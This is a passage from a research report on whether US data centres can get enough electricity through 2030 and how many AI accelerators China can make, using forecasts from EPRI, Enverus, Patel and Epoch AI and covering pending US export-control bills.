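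Engines, fuel cells and small turbines from other companies will add to this, but it is hard to say how many. Strazik said that GE Vernova had a clear view of heavy-duty turbine supply for the next six years, but he was much less sure how many smaller machines competitors could produce. Developers are willing to pay for them. Siemens Energy told investors that customers were paying extra for early delivery because speed mattered more than efficiency, and GE Vernova expected its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

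### New plants and connections on the grid

The grid is adding much more capacity than turbine orders suggest, but most of it is solar panels and batteries. In early 2026, the U.S. Energy Information Administration reported that developers planned to finish about 86 GW of large power projects that year, compared with 53 GW completed in 2025. Developers usually finish some projects late, so the total for 2026 will probably be lower.

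Those figures give each plant's maximum output. A grid operator needs to know what the plant will supply in the hour when the grid is most strained, which in much of the country is on a hot evening as solar output falls. The table gives a rough conversion from maximum output to supply in that hour for the four main types of plant. The percentages at peak are assumptions, and the right values differ by region. PJM, for example, gives solar much less credit than the table does because it also plans for dark winter mornings.

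| Type | Planned for 2026 | Assumed share available at peak | Supply at peak | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43 GW | 20% | 9 GW | 11 GW |
| Batteries | 24 GW | 60% | 14 GW | 0 |
| Wind | 12 GW | 20% | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| Gas | 6 GW | 80% | 5 GW | 4 GW |
| Total | 85 GW | | 30 GW | 19 GW |

85 GW of new plants might meet 30 GW of new demand at peak and 19 GW on average. Nearly half of the peak supply comes from batteries, which don't generate electricity and typically run for only a few hours. A data centre runs all night, so it also needs the energy in the last column.

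Data centres won't get all of either, because the new plants must also replace old ones that close and supply factories, electric cars and homes. If data centres took half of the 30 GW, they would get 15 GW a year, close to the 13 GW increase in grid supply that 451 Research recorded for 2025.

It may be difficult to keep up this pace until 2030. A 2025 tax law ends federal credits for solar and wind projects that start construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. Developers rushed to start projects before the deadline, which should support construction for a few years, but fewer projects could follow. Demand for wind turbines is already weak. GE Vernova's wind orders fell 40% in the second quarter, mainly because American customers facing permitting delays and uncertainty over tariffs bought fewer onshore turbines.

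New gas plants could only partly compensate, because the 2026 plans include just 6 GW of them and the big turbines on order won't arrive until late in the decade.

The new federal rules for large loads should help in the second half of the period. Even if everything goes to plan, a data centre that applies under PJM's proposed process will get its answer around March 2028. If it then has to order a large transformer, which can take two years, it will connect in spring 2030. Sites that need no upgrades could connect much sooner.

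Orders for substation equipment are growing faster than output at some of the factories that make it. Data centres ordered more than $5 billion of grid equipment from GE Vernova in the first half of 2026, over twice as much as in all of 2025. The company expects to ship about 10,500 units of one common kind of switchgear in 2026, up 17% from 9,000. It is also using factories abroad to fill $800 million of American transformer orders. Imports like these are probably the fastest way to relieve the shortage, because transformers are easier to ship than power plants.

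### What the demand forecasts measure

Forecasts of US data centre demand in 2030 differ partly because forecasters disagree about the future and partly because they count different things.

EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, expects data centres to use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030. If total US generation grows 2.5% a year from 2025, it will reach about 5,000 TWh in 2030. Data centres would then use 450–850 TWh, an average of 51–97 GW, which is 30–76 GW more than their 2024 average of 21 GW.

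451 Research instead counts how much power data centres can draw from the grid, excluding on-site generation. In October 2025 it forecast 134 GW by 2030, which is 70 GW more than its later figure of 64 GW for 2025.

Grid Strategies, a consultancy, adds up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with regulators. In its November 2025 report, these forecasts showed data centres adding about 90 GW to peak demand by 2030. Grid Strategies thought this was too high, because analysts who tracked the data centre market expected only about 65 GW. The utilities' forecasts may count the same data centre more than once, because a developer looking for the fastest connection may apply to several utilities.

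Enverus, an energy data company, forecasts 62 GW of new data centre capacity through 2030. It expects on-site plants to serve 22.5 GW of this, which leaves 39.5 GW for the grid.

| Forecast | What it counts | Increase by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI | Average use over the year | 30–76 GW |
| 451 Research | Power available from the grid | 70 GW |
| Grid Strategies | Demand at peak, from utilities' forecasts | 90 GW |
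| Grid Strategies | Demand at peak, from market analysts | 65 GW |
| Enverus | New data centre capacity, including sites with their own power | 62 GW |

EPRI's range is for average power use, which is lower than the capacity needed to supply it. If new AI sites use 70% of their capacity on average, they need 43–109 GW. The other forecasts all fall within that range.

The forecasts agree, but there is reason to doubt them. Three of them project an increase of 60–70 GW over five years, or 12–14 GW a year, which is what the grid alone added in 2025. They therefore imply that annual additions to data centre supply will stop rising. That could happen if interconnection and equipment are the real limits. But Patel put US additions in 2026 at about 20 GW of IT load, or 25 GW of supply. If that is right and Enverus is also counting supply, 2026 accounts for 40% of Enverus's five-year total, leaving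 37 GW for the next four years. Annual additions would then have to fall sharply just as on-site plants and new grid rules started to help.

### The 170 GW comparison

Patel's forecast is much higher because it starts from chips. Patel expects the world to add 30 GW of AI capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027, 70 GW in 2028 and 90–100 GW in 2029. The United States currently gets about 70% of new capacity, and the table assumes it keeps that share. The last column multiplies IT load by 1.25 to include cooling and other losses.

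| Year | World | United States at 70% | Supply needed at US sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 21 GW | 26 GW |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 35 GW | 44 GW |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 49 GW | 61 GW |
| 2029 | 90–100 GW | 63–70 GW | 79–88 GW |
| Total | 240–250 GW | 168–175 GW | 210–219 GW |

Patel's forecast implies a US total of about 170 GW, 2.7 times Enverus's 62 GW, even though it stops a year earlier and leaves out ordinary computing. The gap would probably be wider if both were measured on the same basis. If Enverus's figure is for the supply to the whole site, the comparable US total from Patel's forecast is at least 210 GW, or 3.4 times as much.

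Two other adjustments reduce the need for new supply. Chips seldom all run at full power at once, so a site can sometimes install more of them than its rated supply suggests. Owners will also unplug old chips and reuse their power, but this can free at most about 30 GW, which is what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw. If the new sites need 15% less supply than their rated load and owners reuse 20 GW, the United States would still need about 160 GW of new supply by the end of 2029.

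Patel's starting point of 30 GW may also be a little high. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million accelerators in 2026. If each draws 1,400 watts, the rating of a B300, they and the equipment around them would need about 14 GW of IT power. Chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and others would have to use the remaining 16 GW, which seems a lot given Nvidia's market position. Some of the 30 GW may be in buildings that are ready before their chips, or Epoch AI's count may be too low. If the whole forecast were cut by a fifth, the United States would still add about 135 GW of IT load.

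It is unclear whether customers would pay for so much computing. At the rental price of $10–13 billion per gigawatt in Patel's interview, 170 GW would cost them $1.7–2.2 trillion a year. Patel estimated in the spring that OpenAI and Anthropic, the biggest customers, each had only 2–2.5 GW, but both were growing extremely quickly, and he expected each to reach at least 5 GW by the end of the year. The four largest cloud and internet companies planned to spend about $600 billion in 2026, partly on sites and power for later years. Those plans are strong evidence that the companies expect to keep growing in 2027 and 2028, but much weaker evidence of what they expect in 2029.

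If sites with 212 GW of supply used 70% of it on average, they would consume 1,300 TWh a year, or 29% of US electricity generation in 2025. EPRI's highest case for all data centres is 17%.

### How lithography limits the chip supply

Patel expects the supply of ASML's EUV machines to be the main limit by 2030. Factories use these machines to make the logic dies in accelerators and most of the memory beside those dies.

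A rough calculation of how many machines a gigawatt of AI capacity requires relies on assumed wafer yields, numbers of exposures and machine speed.

- With 1,000-watt chips, a gigawatt of IT power runs about 570,000 accelerators. Each has two large logic dies and eight memory stacks of 12 dies.
- If a wafer yields 40 good logic dies, the accelerators need 29,000 logic wafers. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer, that makes about 0.6 million exposures.
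- If a memory wafer yields 400 good dies, they need 138,000 memory wafers. At five exposures each, that adds 0.7 million.
- Processors and network chips might add another 0.1 million, for a total of 1.4 million.
- A machine that averages 80 exposures an hour over the whole year, including downtime, makes about 700,000.

A gigawatt therefore takes about two machines working for a year. By this estimate, the 30 GW of 2026 would occupy 60 machines and 95 GW in 2029 would occupy 190, so the AI industry would need 130 more in three years. ASML has been delivering about 50 a year in the mid-2020s, or 150 in three years. At that rate, AI would take almost nine-tenths of them, while makers of phones, personal computers and ordinary servers want new machines too.

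ASML can raise its output of lithography machines only slowly, because they depend on parts that very few companies can make, such as mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Chipmakers also need time to build factories to house the machines. Chips that go into servers in 2029 will mostly come from factories already under construction or planned by 2027.

The number of machines per gigawatt could be well above or below two. If the same silicon draws 1,400 watts instead of 1,000, a gigawatt needs 30% fewer accelerators and about 1.4 machines. The industry would then need only about 90 extra machines by 2029. Lower yields or more EUV layers would raise the number of machines per gigawatt. Chipmakers can also move existing machines from phone chips to AI chips, if AI companies pay enough. The calculation therefore suggests that growth of 20 GW a year would be hard to continue for long after 2029,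 but it doesn't rule out reaching 95 GW that year.

Companies could get around the EUV limit by making accelerators on older processes that don't need it, as TSMC did for Nvidia's A100. Such chips use much more electricity for the same amount of computing. The A100, for example, needs about three times as much as the B200. That might be reasonable in a country with spare power, but it would be a poor choice for an American company waiting for a substation.

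### Which limit comes first

Patel argued that US companies will find the power because they can pay for speed and choose from many suppliers. This was broadly right in 2026, but another 50 GW from engines and trailer-mounted turbines is harder to find than another 5 GW, and having many suppliers helps less if they all need the same electricians, transformers and gas pipelines.

A fairly generous estimate is that US data centres can get 47 GW of new supply a year. The grid keeps adding 13 GW a year for them, as in 2025. On-site plants add another 15 GW, about half from large turbine makers and half from other suppliers. The remaining 19 GW comes from spare grid capacity, if data centres agree to cut their use at peak times and utilities can connect, within four years, the full 76 GW that Ostrovsky describes.

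Each part of the total could be wrong. Enverus's figure of 22.5 GW of on-site power through 2030 works out to less than 5 GW a year, while Patel expects on-site plants to serve about half of all new capacity by then. Flexible connections are the most doubtful part, because almost none existed in 2026 and most grid operators will not have final rules until 2027 or later. Without them, the total would be 28 GW a year, only slightly more than the country appears to have added in 2026.

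Under Patel's chip forecast, US sites would need 44 GW of new power in 2027, so adding 47 GW a year would be just enough. The same rate would fall 14 GW short in 2028 and at least 32 GW short in 2029. If only 28 GW were added each year, the shortage would return in 2027. To meet the whole forecast, annual additions would have to more than triple between 2026 and 2029, to around 80 GW or more. The gas boom of the 2000s added an average of 25 GW a year.

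Slower growth in chip production would change the result. If memory and EUV shortages held the world to 60 GW of new AI capacity in 2029 instead of 95 GW, US sites would need 52 GW, which the generous estimate would almost cover. Chips and power would then be short at about the same time, as they were in 2026. If world additions stayed at 50 GW a year, the United States would need only 44 GW, and chips would be the main limit.

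Power will therefore probably become the tighter limit again by about 2028 if chip production grows nearly as fast as Patel expects. The date could be off by at least a year or two either way, mainly because nobody yet knows how much power flexible connections will provide. The low forecasts from Enverus and others are probably too low, since they leave little room for growth after 2026, but 170 GW looks too high for the United States.

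If US power ran short, American companies could install the extra chips in Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with electricity and permission to import them. In 2029, 47 GW of new US supply would run about 38 GW of IT load. If the world added 95 GW of IT load that year, the US share would fall from 70% to 40%, but the country would still add nearly twice as much AI capacity as in 2026.

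## 2027 to 2030: how many AI chips China can expect to make

Chinese chip designers have fewer alternatives in a shortage than American companies, which can buy other generators or install their chips abroad if they can't get turbines. Huawei will probably use up its foreign memory in 2026, and after that its output will depend mainly on Chinese factories. SMIC and CXMT are both expanding fast, but CXMT's HBM production is newer and much smaller than SMIC's production of logic dies.

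### How many accelerators the logic wafers could supply

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. According to TrendForce, Nikkei's sources said in February 2026 that China as a whole aimed to go from fewer than 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000 within one to two years. Some of them said Beijing wanted to add another 500,000 by 2030.

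The figures for 2027 and early 2028 are fairly close, but they imply very different rates of growth. SMIC would need to expand by less than 80% to get from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000. On Nikkei's count, China would need a fivefold increase. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers the possibility that foundries such as SMIC will double their capacity. That would mean about 90,000 wafers a month if the 45,000 figure is right, or about 40,000 if Nikkei's starting point is.

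A 300 mm wafer fits about 143 whole dies of 400 mm², the size Huawei uses in the Ascend 950. Each Ascend 950 needs two, so one wafer supplies about 36 units if half the dies work and 14 if only 20% do. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of finished packages work, which reduces these figures to 29 and 11. The table shows how many Ascend 950s China could make in a year if it used all its advanced wafers for them.

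| Wafers a month | Units a year at 20% yield | Units a year at 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.7 million | 6.9 million |
| 80,000 (forecast for SMIC in 2027) | 11 million | 27 million |
| 100,000 (Nikkei's target for 2027 or early 2028) | 14 million | 34 million |
| 600,000 (Nikkei's target for 2030) | 82 million | 206 million |

Phones and other products need some of these wafers, but Huawei doesn't need all of them for its accelerators. Patel and colleagues expected Ascend production to take at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. Even at a 20% yield, those wafers would supply nearly twice as many accelerators as Huawei expects to ship in 2026. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the available logic dies. They expected it to make about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone.

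Memory is therefore Huawei's tighter limit, but logic wafers are scarce for other companies. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) describe SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that the company was raising prices. But that figure covers all of SMIC's production, including the many chips it makes on older processes.

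Huawei may be able to leave more of SMIC's capacity to its rivals. Patel and colleagues cite reports that a group of new factories, which they believe Huawei owns and operates, could produce more than SMIC in 2026. Nikkei's lower count, which includes several Huawei-linked companies, suggests that the factories had not outproduced SMIC by February. One of those companies, PengXinWei, runs pilot production lines for Huawei.

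SMIC also has to wait for equipment. In November 2026 it said some orders were taking more than 24 months to arrive (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). A machine ordered now with that delivery time would arrive at the end of 2028 and contribute to finished accelerators in 2029. So SMIC's output through 2028 will come largely from equipment it already has or has on order.

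### How much memory Chinese factories could supply

Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's forecasts for CXMT's HBM wafers to estimate how many accelerators Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. With the same five-month lag as in Epoch's 2026 estimate, accelerators finished in 2028 use memory wafers that CXMT starts between August 2027 and July 2028. The middle row of the table gives the average rate over those 12 months, assuming CXMT grows steadily between the year-end figures.

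| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers a month at the end of the year | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Average a month for accelerators finished that year | 9,000 | 32,000 | 60,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |

Epoch AI lowers Huawei's share each year because Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also making more accelerators. It assumes that XMC produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and supplies all of it to Huawei.

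On these assumptions, Huawei's output of chips using Chinese HBM would rise from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. The 2028 figure equals about a million Ascend 960s, since each should roughly match an H100. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100e that year, so Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

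The estimate assumes that CXMT will get better at making HBM as well as make more of it. Huawei's supply of HBM wafers grows about sixfold between 2026 and 2028, but the memory in its finished chips grows about twelvefold. For that to happen, CXMT and Huawei's packaging companies would have to get about twice as much usable memory from each wafer. If they didn't improve at all, Huawei's 2028 output would be closer to 500,000 H100e.

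Yields could plausibly improve because the product is new, but CXMT also has to make taller stacks to fit more memory in the same space, and taller stacks fail more often. If each layer has a 98% chance of working, 85% of 8-layer stacks work, compared with 78% of 12-layer stacks.

Making a million Ascend 960s wouldn't strain SMIC's capacity. Huawei is making the 960 on the same process as the 950, so the new chip probably needs about twice as much silicon to double the performance. If that means four 400 mm² dies per unit, a million units would take about 6,000 wafers a month at a 50% yield or 15,000 at 20%. Packaging could still limit Huawei's output, in which case Epoch AI notes that its own figures would be upper bounds.

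### Why extra memory won't be enough

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia's output of computing power is therefore almost 200 times Huawei's.

By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have only 11 times as much HBM as Huawei but 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for an overall gap in computing power of about 100 times. If Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte had stayed at 2.7 times, the overall gap would have narrowed to 30 times. This is why Epoch AI says Huawei's main limit starts to shift from memory to chip performance.

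Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip in 2028, the Rubin Ultra, to perform 38,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second with 256 GB of memory. Huawei's 960 should perform about 4,000 trillion with 288 GB. The comparison depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in each chip. In early reports the Rubin Ultra had 1 TB, but more recent ones describe versions with as little as 192 GB. At 1 TB per chip, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many chips from the same supply of memory, and its lead over Huawei might be 25 or 30 times instead of 100.

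The gap is also smaller for work that depends on memory bandwidth. By that measure, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Huawei's chips are weaker mainly because SMIC can't print transistors as densely as TSMC. SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by about 20%. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. If denser transistors provide a 20% gain and better design provides none, Huawei will need 3.3 times as much silicon in each package. Bigger packages have more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more good dies and memory.

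If Huawei succeeds, the 970 will be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Huawei could get more computing power from its memory by putting less of it beside each logic die, but then it would need many more logic wafers. To match Nvidia's 2028 ratio of computing power to memory, it would have to produce about 9 million H100e from the same HBM. With dies like the 950's, that would take about 50,000 wafers a month at a 50% yield or 130,000 at 20%. SMIC's wafer output could then limit production again.

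### An optimistic case for 2030

Chinese memory production should keep growing after 2028. Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT will triple its total memory capacity by 2030, and Epoch expects HBM's share of CXMT's wafers to rise from 9% in 2026 to more than 30%. Together, these changes would increase CXMT's HBM wafers about tenfold from the end of 2026.

In an optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese memory makers will together make 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That gives 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12–18 million H100e in 2030, which is 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Nvidia will presumably be making much more by 2030, so Huawei's output would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's that year.

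Epoch AI calls this a rough calculation. It assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, and that the chip is about four times as fast as an H100 and has 384 GB of memory. Nobody outside Huawei knows the chip's actual specifications. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make 3 million to 4.5 million units, so much of the increase would come from better chips.

The wafer assumption is also generous. Other estimates put China's total memory capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030, which would reduce Huawei's output to about 8–13 million H100e, all else being equal. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach only 490,000 wafers by 2030. The later SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI used imply CXMT will reach about 500,000 by the end of 2028, so expectations have risen a good deal.

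### Patel's forecast of gigawatts

Dylan Patel gave a higher forecast in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He expects China to add 5–10 GW of domestically made chips in 2028, with SMIC and CXMT making enough parts for "many millions" of units a year. He also thinks China could add 50 GW in 2029, partly with foreign chips.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger provides about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power. The table uses that figure to convert Patel's forecasts. It also includes a third forecast, from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's report for the Council on Foreign Relations.

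| Forecast | What it counts | Year | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high scenario | Huawei's chips | 2027 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM | 2028 | 1 million |
| Patel | All chips made in China | 2028 | 2.4–4.8 million |
| Patel | All chips installed in China, including imports | 2029 | 24 million if all were Ascends |
| Epoch AI, optimistic case | Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM | 2030 | 12–18 million |

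In McGuire's high scenario, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027. He chose aggressive numbers to show that Huawei would still produce only 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027. In his median scenario, Huawei makes 2 million chips that year and produces 1% of Nvidia's computing power. He didn't work out where the memory would come from. Four million 950s with 96 GB each would need about 40% more high-bandwidth memory than Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese factories in 2028, so most of them would have to use slower memory.

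Patel's 2028 forecast is closer to Epoch AI's than it looks, because Epoch AI leaves out Chinese designers other than Huawei. They would get 35% of CXMT's HBM in 2028, and if they used it as well as Huawei does, the total would rise from 1 million H100e to about 1.5 million. Epoch AI also leaves out chips like the 950PR, which probably don't use HBM. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of those a year, they would add almost 0.4 million H100e. The combined 1.9 million H100e would draw about 4 GW, slightly below the bottom of Patel's range. The two forecasts aren't independent, though, because Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, supplied the CXMT figures that Epoch AI used.

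They differ much more for 2029. On the path that Epoch AI describes, CXMT's HBM wafers would nearly double again that year. If the new Ascend 970 also got twice as much computing power from each gigabyte, Chinese companies would produce about 6 million H100e with Chinese HBM. That is about 12 GW at Horinger's efficiency. To reach 50 GW, China would have to import the other 38 GW, or about 16 million chips like Nvidia's B300, nearly three times as many chips as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship worldwide in 2026.

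Without imports, 50 GW would take as much silicon as about 48 million Ascend 950s. At a 50% yield, making them would require 140,000 logic wafers a month, more than the target Nikkei reported for 2027 or early 2028, and a huge increase in memory. So 50 GW in 2029 looks much too high. The number came from the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, who asked whether China could add that much. Dylan Patel called it "completely reasonable" but didn't say how it would split between domestic and foreign chips. He argued mainly that China is very good at expanding manufacturing quickly.

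Patel also said that 50 GW of mostly Chinese chips would be worth only about 20 GW of American ones. That implies 40% of the performance per watt, which is close to how the 910Cs at Horinger compare with recent Nvidia chips today. If performance per watt improves by 40% a year for American chips and 20% for Chinese chips until 2029, the same 50 GW would be worth 12 or 13 GW of American chips.

### Chips without HBM

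Huawei could raise its output sooner by making more 950PRs, which use ordinary memory. CXMT uses more than 90% of its wafers for ordinary memory in 2026. If a wafer supplies 1,000 GB of good memory, which is probably a low estimate, a million 950PRs a year with 128 GB each would take 11,000 wafers a month, or about 3% of CXMT's capacity at the end of 2026. With 20,000 logic wafers a month, Huawei could make 2.7–6.9 million 950PRs a year, or 1.4–3.5 million H100e. Even the lower figure is more than Epoch AI's estimate of output in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone.

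The 950PR's low bandwidth would still make it a poor chip for decode. Huawei's plans through 2029 don't include more chips like it, although a severe shortage might change those plans. New kinds of AI model could also need less bandwidth, but Epoch AI notes that this would help Nvidia too.

Ordinary memory is also expensive now because AI companies are buying so much memory of every kind. Pan and Baptista report that SMIC expects memory supply to catch up with demand in the second half of 2028. Until then, CXMT can sell its memory to phone and computer makers at good prices, so it has less reason to convert factories to a new product with low yields. Pressure from Beijing may matter more than prices, since a state investment fund put $2 billion into CXMT.

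### Smuggled and imported chips

Smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's output, but Huawei would need a very large amount to gain much ground on Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a scenario where Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. This would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte and raise Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible. Smuggling as much HBM as Chinese factories supply would cost about $4 billion and double Huawei's output, but even that would be about 35 times the amount Epoch AI estimates will be smuggled in 2026.

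Imports of finished chips could supply much more computing power. McGuire considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the 2026 sales would have supplied three times as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce from Chinese HBM in 2028. Those sales would have taken only 9% of the computing power Nvidia produced. A political agreement to allow such sales could therefore increase China's supply faster than any new factory could.

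Such an agreement looked unlikely in early December 2026. Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, and Congress was preparing to tighten the rules, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk estimated this remote use at about a million H100e, more than Huawei's entire output in 2026.

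A second bill, the Chip Security Act, would require sellers to track the location or inventory of exported chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China.

If the 18-month ban began at the start of 2027, it would end in mid-2028, so a later government could allow large sales before 2030. Beijing would also have to agree. It discouraged the use of Nvidia chips in China in 2026 and may be even less willing to depend on them once Chinese companies can make several million accelerators a year.

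### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's long-term plan to compensate for SMIC's weak processes is *LogicFolding*, which stacks one layer of logic on another. The factory joins the layers with *hybrid bonding*, in which tiny copper pads on the two surfaces fuse directly. This allows many more connections than the solder bumps in ordinary HBM stacks, so the two layers can work as a single chip. Signals can also take a short vertical route instead of crossing the die, which saves time and power.

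Huawei first used LogicFolding in a 2026 phone chip, where it folded only the most critical parts. It claims 54% more transistors per square millimetre of chip area, and either 41% lower power use or a 13% higher clock speed. It doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until the 990 in 2030. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by stacking 5 nm-class dies.

An accelerator is much harder to fold than a phone chip. It produces hundreds of watts of heat instead of about 10, and its dies are bigger. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, both dies would be good in about half of two-die phone stacks, but in only 12% of two-die stacks made from 400 mm² dies. Huawei could avoid most of this loss by testing the dies first and stacking only good ones, but it would have to place every die individually and very precisely.

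LogicFolding also doesn't save wafers, because a two-layer chip takes about twice as much wafer area to make as a one-layer chip of the same width. Its main benefit is more computing power in each package, with faster connections, which would help Huawei get more from its limited HBM.

China is better placed in packaging than in lithography. YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips, already uses hybrid bonding, and US export controls don't cover much of the equipment. Besi, a leading Dutch supplier, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Some of those machines may be for memory makers, so the sales don't prove that Huawei is close to making folded accelerators.

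Even if Huawei keeps to its schedule, LogicFolding will have little effect on total output before 2031. Nvidia should also start stacking logic sooner, in 2028 according to Epoch AI, with dies made on a 1.6 nm-class process.

### Chinese lithography and the MATCH Act

China's output at the end of the decade will depend heavily on whether SMIC and CXMT can buy more immersion DUV scanners, lithography machines that shine light through a layer of water. If an advanced logic wafer needs 35 exposures and a scanner makes 120,000 exposures a month, one scanner can support about 3,400 wafers a month. At that rate, SMIC would need about 10 more scanners to expand from 45,000 to 80,000 wafers a month, while China would need nearly 150 more to expand from 100,000 to 600,000. ASML sells more than 100 immersion machines a year worldwide, so China could perhaps get enough by 2030 if governments allowed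 the sales.

China can't yet replace foreign lithography machines with its own. SMEE, a Chinese company, has developed an immersion scanner, but no factory is confirmed to use it for production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines for more advanced lithography, such as EUV, until after 2030. The last stages of development can be slow. ASML shipped its first pre-production EUV machine in 2010, but chipmakers didn't use EUV in volume until about 2019.

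The MATCH Act, a US bill, is meant to cut off this supply. As introduced in Congress, it would have banned the sale and servicing of immersion scanners and other "chokepoint" equipment anywhere in China, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. It would also have cut off all foreign equipment and technical support for factories run by SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong and YMTC. US officials would have had 60 days to list the equipment and factories covered, and allied governments 150 days to adopt similar controls before Washington acted without them.

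Lawmakers have since softened the bill. An amendment removed one type of etching machine from the country-wide ban, leaving only DUV scanners covered, Tom's Hardware reports. In later negotiations, lawmakers also dropped the outright ban on servicing. Companies such as ASML would instead need US permission to service restricted machines in China, Faisal reports.

The bill's chances improved during 2026. In July, legislators added it and the two chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Beijing called a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress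 had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

The Dutch government may resist the bill, whose reach over ASML's sales to China it called unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). China still provides about 20% of ASML's revenue. Washington can pressure ASML because its machines contain American parts, but a dispute could delay the new controls. Chinese factories used earlier delays to build up stocks.

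If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would run until late May 2027. A ban on new machines after that would have little effect on accelerators finished in 2027, because the factories that will make them already have most of their equipment. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, so much of its planned growth in 2028 might survive. But factories need spare parts and repairs, and a strict policy on service permits could reduce output from machines they already own.

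The effect would be greater in 2029 and 2030. Nikkei's target of 600,000 logic wafers and Epoch AI's optimistic case of 2 million memory wafers both require many more scanners, and SMIC and CXMT would be competing for those China could still buy or make. Losing access to equipment would probably hurt CXMT's accelerator memory business first. Huawei needs much more HBM than it gets today, but it could meet its 2028 logic needs with a small share of SMIC's planned wafers.

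## How far earlier forecasts of US power and Chinese chips missed

It is too early to check the forecasts for 2030, but forecasters also made predictions in 2024 and 2025 about nearer dates, and several have since changed their 2030 figures. On the whole, they underestimated both Huawei's output and US data centres' demand for power, though for different reasons.

### The 200,000 chips

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce for industry and security, told a congressional hearing that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying capacity would be "at or below 200,000". Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000,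 according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

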